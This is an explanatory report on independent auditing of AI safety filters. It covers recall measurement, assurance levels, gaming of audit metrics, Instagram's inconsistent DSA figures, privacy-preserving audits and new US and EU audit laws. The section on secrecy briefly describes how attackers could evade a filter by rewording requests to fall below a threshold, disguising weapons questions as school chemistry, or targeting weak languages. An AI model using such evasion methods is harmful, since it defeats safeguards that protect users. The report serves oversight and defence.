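The developer reports its own error rates and change logs, so readers have to take them on trust unless an outsider checks them. Anyone with an ordinary account can do some of this checking by sending test requests and comparing the results with the policy. But several important questions can't be answered this way, and each requires a different kind of access.

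| What she cannot establish | Access that would settle it |
|---|---|
| How many violations the filter misses in real traffic | A random sample of the requests it let through, with total counts |
| Whether the filter or the main model refused a request | The filter's own verdicts, or a setting that isolates it |
| How a different threshold would change the results | The filter's scores and its current threshold |
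| Whether other customers get the same filter | Version identifiers and records of which traffic goes to which version |
| Whether the written rule decides the verdict | Permission to delete or reverse a rule and run the test again |

Comparing a service's refusals with its filter on and off can leave the filter's recall very uncertain. Suppose an auditor sends 400 requests that all violate the policy. The service refuses 380 of them with the filter on and 340 with it off, so the filter stopped 40 of the 60 requests that the main model would have answered. The auditor can't tell how many of the other 340 the filter would have flagged, so its recall on all 400 could be anywhere from 10% to 95%. To measure it, she needs the filter's output for every request, or a version of the main model trained not to refuse anything. A developer could truthfully report that its safeguards stop 95% of these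 requests, but a reader who took that figure as the filter's recall might be badly wrong.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Confidence it supports | Rough cost |
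|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the system through its API, with classifiers on or off | No glaring problems found, but the auditor takes most company statements on trust | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training and testing logs, staff interviews | Can detect negligence and cherry-picked results in the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
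| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Can detect most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Can detect deliberate, well-funded deception | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates. In January, they thought companies could manage AAL-1 immediately and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in a larger market for audits. Even so, Brundage and colleagues openly describe what each level would miss.

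An AAL-1 auditor could check the claim "this filter enforces this policy with at least 90% recall" if she could see the filter's verdicts on her own test requests. If she sent 300 violating requests, she could be 95% confident that the true recall was at least 90% only if the filter missed no more than about 21. But her result would apply only to requests like the ones she wrote, and she would have to trust that the company gives customers the same filter.

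An AAL-2 auditor would verify that the system she tested is the one in service. The access that Brundage and colleagues list for this level includes samples of training and testing logs but no records of live requests, so she still couldn't measure recall on real traffic. If the developer also gave her a random sample of the traffic that the filter let through, AAL-2 would be enough for a claim about a fixed past period, assuming nobody had doctored the sample.

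The claim is also in the present tense (the filter "enforces" the policy), but the developer could relax the threshold the day after the auditor leaves. AAL-3 is the lowest level that supports the claim as written, because the auditor could demand live records and would keep monitoring the system for changes. AAL-4 is necessary only if the developer might be forging the logs.

An AAL-2 audit with a traffic sample, plus automatic alerts when the filter or its threshold changes, would answer most of a school's questions about one filter at much lower cost than a multi-year inspection of the entire company. The auditor would have to say which products and platforms she had covered. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about a company's best-known product but miss a riskier one.

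### Who decides what counts as a miss?

Even an auditor with enough access can reach a misleading result if the developer controls the test. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 violations and the filter catches 850 of them, a recall of 85%. The developer's reviewers then look at the 150 misses and decide that 60 were permitted after all. Recall is now 850 out of 940, or 90.4%, so the unchanged filter passes a 90% target.

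Some of those 60 decisions might be correct, since a vague clause can support either verdict. The auditor therefore needs to define a violation before she sees the results, and she should apply that definition to the flagged requests as well as the missed ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success in advance. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company prefers.

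The choice of sample matters just as much. A sample of only conversations the filter flagged, like the one TikTok may have used, makes recall look excellent. A sample of only English conversations can hide the fact that the filter barely works in Maltese. The auditor should draw the sample herself from the full record and choose which categories and languages to examine separately. She should also keep her test requests private, or the developer could train the filter to pass them.

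Payment is harder to fix. If the company chooses and pays its auditor, she may soften her findings to keep the work, even if her fee doesn't depend on what she finds. Brundage and colleagues suggested that someone other than the audited company should fund AAL-3 audits, and wanted progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026. Financial audit firms often face limits on the share of their income that may come from one client, typically 10% or 15%. An AI auditor may struggle to stay below that because there are so few leading developers. Many of the people qualified to do the work also hold shares in those companies.

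Alternatively, a regulator could collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors. This would stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm but would also give the government more influence over the results, which some developers would resist.

### What an audit did for Instagram's numbers

Very large online platforms in the EU already undergo independent annual audits under the DSA. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compared Instagram's transparency reports with the EU's database of individual moderation decisions, the company's risk assessment and an audit by Ernst & Young. The reports and the database gave very different counts of terminated accounts.

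| Transparency report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database | Report minus database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million | 6.3 million |
| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million | 5.4 million |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million | −5.3 million |

Instagram's reports gave a higher figure than the database twice and a lower one the third time, so missing database entries can't explain the whole pattern. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because the reports refer to account "terminations" while the database entries often refer to "restrictions".

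Individual reports also had problems. The categories listed in the first report cover only 4.9 million of 76.3 million content removals, leaving about 94% without a named category. Many of these may have been spam, which Instagram added as a category in its second report, where it made up 80% of removals.

Sekwenz and colleagues report that Ernst & Young judged Meta's moderation systems largely adequate. The auditor noted that the way Instagram logged decisions made it hard to check whether the database was complete, and that the company had no fully standardised process for reconciling the figures. But it did not measure the gap or fully reconcile the figures itself. The audit therefore identified a likely cause of the inconsistent data but did not fix the problem. A reader who saw only the favourable overall judgment would not have learned about the gap, which anyone could find by subtracting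 one public figure from another.

These figures predate the EU's standard reporting template, but Trujillo and colleagues still found inconsistent and incomplete data at all eight platforms after the template became compulsory. In its August 2025 *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram*, Meta acknowledged that process or product limitations had sometimes prevented it from giving figures for Instagram alone.

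Sekwenz and colleagues want future audits to check that sources agree. For a safety classifier, the auditor would confirm that the flagged and passed requests add up to the total the classifier read, then compare those counts with the raw logs. She should publish the size of any gap. The Instagram comparison also shows that outsiders can find a discrepancy without special access if a company has to publish figures on the same activity in two places. They may still need the raw records to learn which figure is right.

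### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Someone who knows a filter's scores and threshold can reword a request until it scores just below the threshold. Detailed exemptions show attackers how to disguise a request, such as by presenting a weapons question as school chemistry. Attackers can also use error rates by category to find where the filter is weakest. Anthropic made a related argument when it defended Fable 5's invisible safeguard. The logs also contain other people's medical questions, business plans and confessions.

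The argument for secrecy is strongest for thresholds, and the public loses little by not seeing them. Knowing that a threshold is 0.6 doesn't help a school, which needs to know how many violations get through at that setting. Developers can therefore disclose thresholds only to the auditor.

Outsiders find it much harder to hold a developer to its rules if those rules are secret, so the general rules should be public. The developer can reasonably withhold borderline examples on a subject such as nerve agents, where the examples could teach someone how to cause harm, but it has little reason to withhold them for spam.

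The hardest decision is whether to publish error rates by category. Suppose a filter catches 90% of violating requests in English and 40% in Maltese. If each attempt has an independent chance of success, an attacker needs ten attempts on average in English and fewer than two in Maltese. Publishing the rates would save an attacker who would otherwise have used English about eight attempts. That helps him little if failed attempts have no consequences, but a lot if each one risks a banned account or a call to the police. A Maltese school couldn't discover the weakness by testing the filter itself, because it can't run hundreds of forbidden requests.

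How much may stay secret depends on the harm. For self-harm or bullying, many people need the figures to decide how much supervision to provide, and the person at risk is often the user. For chemical weapons, ordinary customers have little use for a breakdown by language, and a single successful attempt at misuse could be catastrophic. A developer could publish one overall figure for chemical weapons and give the breakdown to auditors and regulators.

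Secrecy also protects developers from embarrassment, and an outsider can't tell whether a result was withheld for that reason or because publishing it would be dangerous. The auditor should therefore have the final say on which results are too dangerous to publish, and her public report should state what she left out and whether it affects her conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do.

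### Checking a filter without publishing everything

There are several ways to let outsiders check a filter while keeping dangerous or private details out of public view.

| Method | What the public learns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered disclosure | Broad error rates, while auditors and regulators see the details | Some customers never learn that the filter is weak in their language |
| Delayed release | Full details once the developer has fixed a weakness | The figures may describe a filter no longer in use |
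| Confidential access | The auditor's conclusion and a redacted report | Readers have to trust the auditor, and sensitive material could leak |
| Cryptographically attested audit | Signed proof that a named filter got a certain result on an agreed test | Specialised hardware, and no guarantee that the test data were honest |

Delaying disclosure works well for a particular weakness, such as a jailbreak that the developer can fix within weeks. Routine error rates are much less useful when they come late, since a school choosing a chatbot in September has little use for figures on a filter the developer replaced in June.

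Confidential access is the most useful method available now. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a small team examines a rival's secrets in a "clean room" (an isolated space or computer system) and takes no part in decisions that could exploit those secrets. Someone auditing an AI developer could work on the developer's premises or on a monitored device, under a contract that makes the auditor liable for leaks. The full report could go to the developer's board and in some cases to regulators, with a redacted version for everyone else.

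The auditor's sample needs privacy protections because nearly all the traffic in it comes from innocent people. The developer can remove names and have a second AI model do most of the reading. The auditor can send test requests through ordinary accounts that the developer doesn't know are hers. These requests contain nobody's private data and check the filter that real customers get, but they don't measure recall on real traffic. The developer would have to promise in advance not to punish her for breaking the usage policy.

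A cryptographically attested audit reduces how much the two sides have to trust each other. It could work like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that will run the test.
2. The developer loads its filter into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that neither side can look into, and the auditor loads her test requests.
3. The program runs and releases only the totals.
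4. The processor signs a record of which program and which filter it ran.

The developer never sees the test requests, so it can't train on them, and the auditor never gets a copy of the filter. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tested this kind of arrangement using software from the organisation OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

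The signature proves that the calculation ran as described, but not that the data were complete or the labels correct. If a developer deletes 50 misses from its logs before loading them, the enclave will compute the wrong recall and sign it. The developer can partly fix this by publishing a short code calculated from each day's log before the auditor chooses which days to examine. Changing any record later would change the code. Records that the developer never logged would still be missing, so the auditor would have to compare the number of entries with an independent count, such as the one used for billing.

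For most classifier policies, tiered disclosure and confidential access are probably enough. Attestation is worth the extra expense when readers have reason to suspect deliberate deception, or when two governments have to verify each other's companies.

### What the new laws and pledges require

American states have begun to require or regulate AI audits, but none of the measures described here clearly requires an auditor to measure a filter's recall. Illinois has gone furthest, with its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, and it requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duty applies to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham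 & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028.

The Act requires these developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which the Illinois General Assembly defines as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". An auditor could therefore examine a chemical-weapons filter if the developer relies on it to control such a risk, but would have no obvious reason to examine a filter for bullying or homework. The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) page mentions requirements for auditors' access and for publishing results, but no minimum recall or required traffic sample. It also mentions an exemption from the state's freedom-of-information law, so outsiders may not be able to request everything the auditors report.

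The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Act as part of a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work as intended. Auditors who read it that way might well ask for a filter's error rates. But they could instead check only that the developer has a filter and a procedure for reviewing it, which would reveal little about how many violations the filter misses.

The penalties are modest for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary of the Act by Carahsoft, a technology reseller. The $1 million maximum is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the threshold, and is about what Brundage and colleagues think a single AAL-2 audit would cost. Illinois could accept a federal audit requirement in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, according to Morrison Foerster's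 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

California's new law regulates AI auditors but does not itself require any audits. The text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit", one that assesses controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". An audit of a filter could qualify if the developer needs the filter to comply with the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. According to local reporter Ramos, a companion law, SB 813, establishes a framework for independent audits of compliance with state law.

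AB 1405's independence rules address several of the problems described above. Auditors may not review their own work or have a financial interest that would compromise their judgment. They may not assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. But the law allows ordinary payment from the company and doesn't say who draws the sample or defines an error.

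The law also requires the audit report to describe its limitations, including "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available". This could help prevent false assurance, because an auditor who never saw live traffic would have to say so. However, the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Licensed accountants may follow their own professional standards instead of these rules on reports and independence.

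The EU's audits come closer to covering enforcement. The DSA requires annual independent audits of very large platforms and search engines, and ChatGPT now counts as a very large search engine. The law also requires companies to report error rates for automated moderation, which gives auditors a reason to check those figures, though Instagram's experience suggests they may not check them very thoroughly.

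In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would accept them too, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could be well placed to notice a lowered threshold or a delayed update. But both pledges are voluntary, and a promise to admit evaluators doesn't by itself entitle them to sample the traffic a filter let through or to publish what they find.
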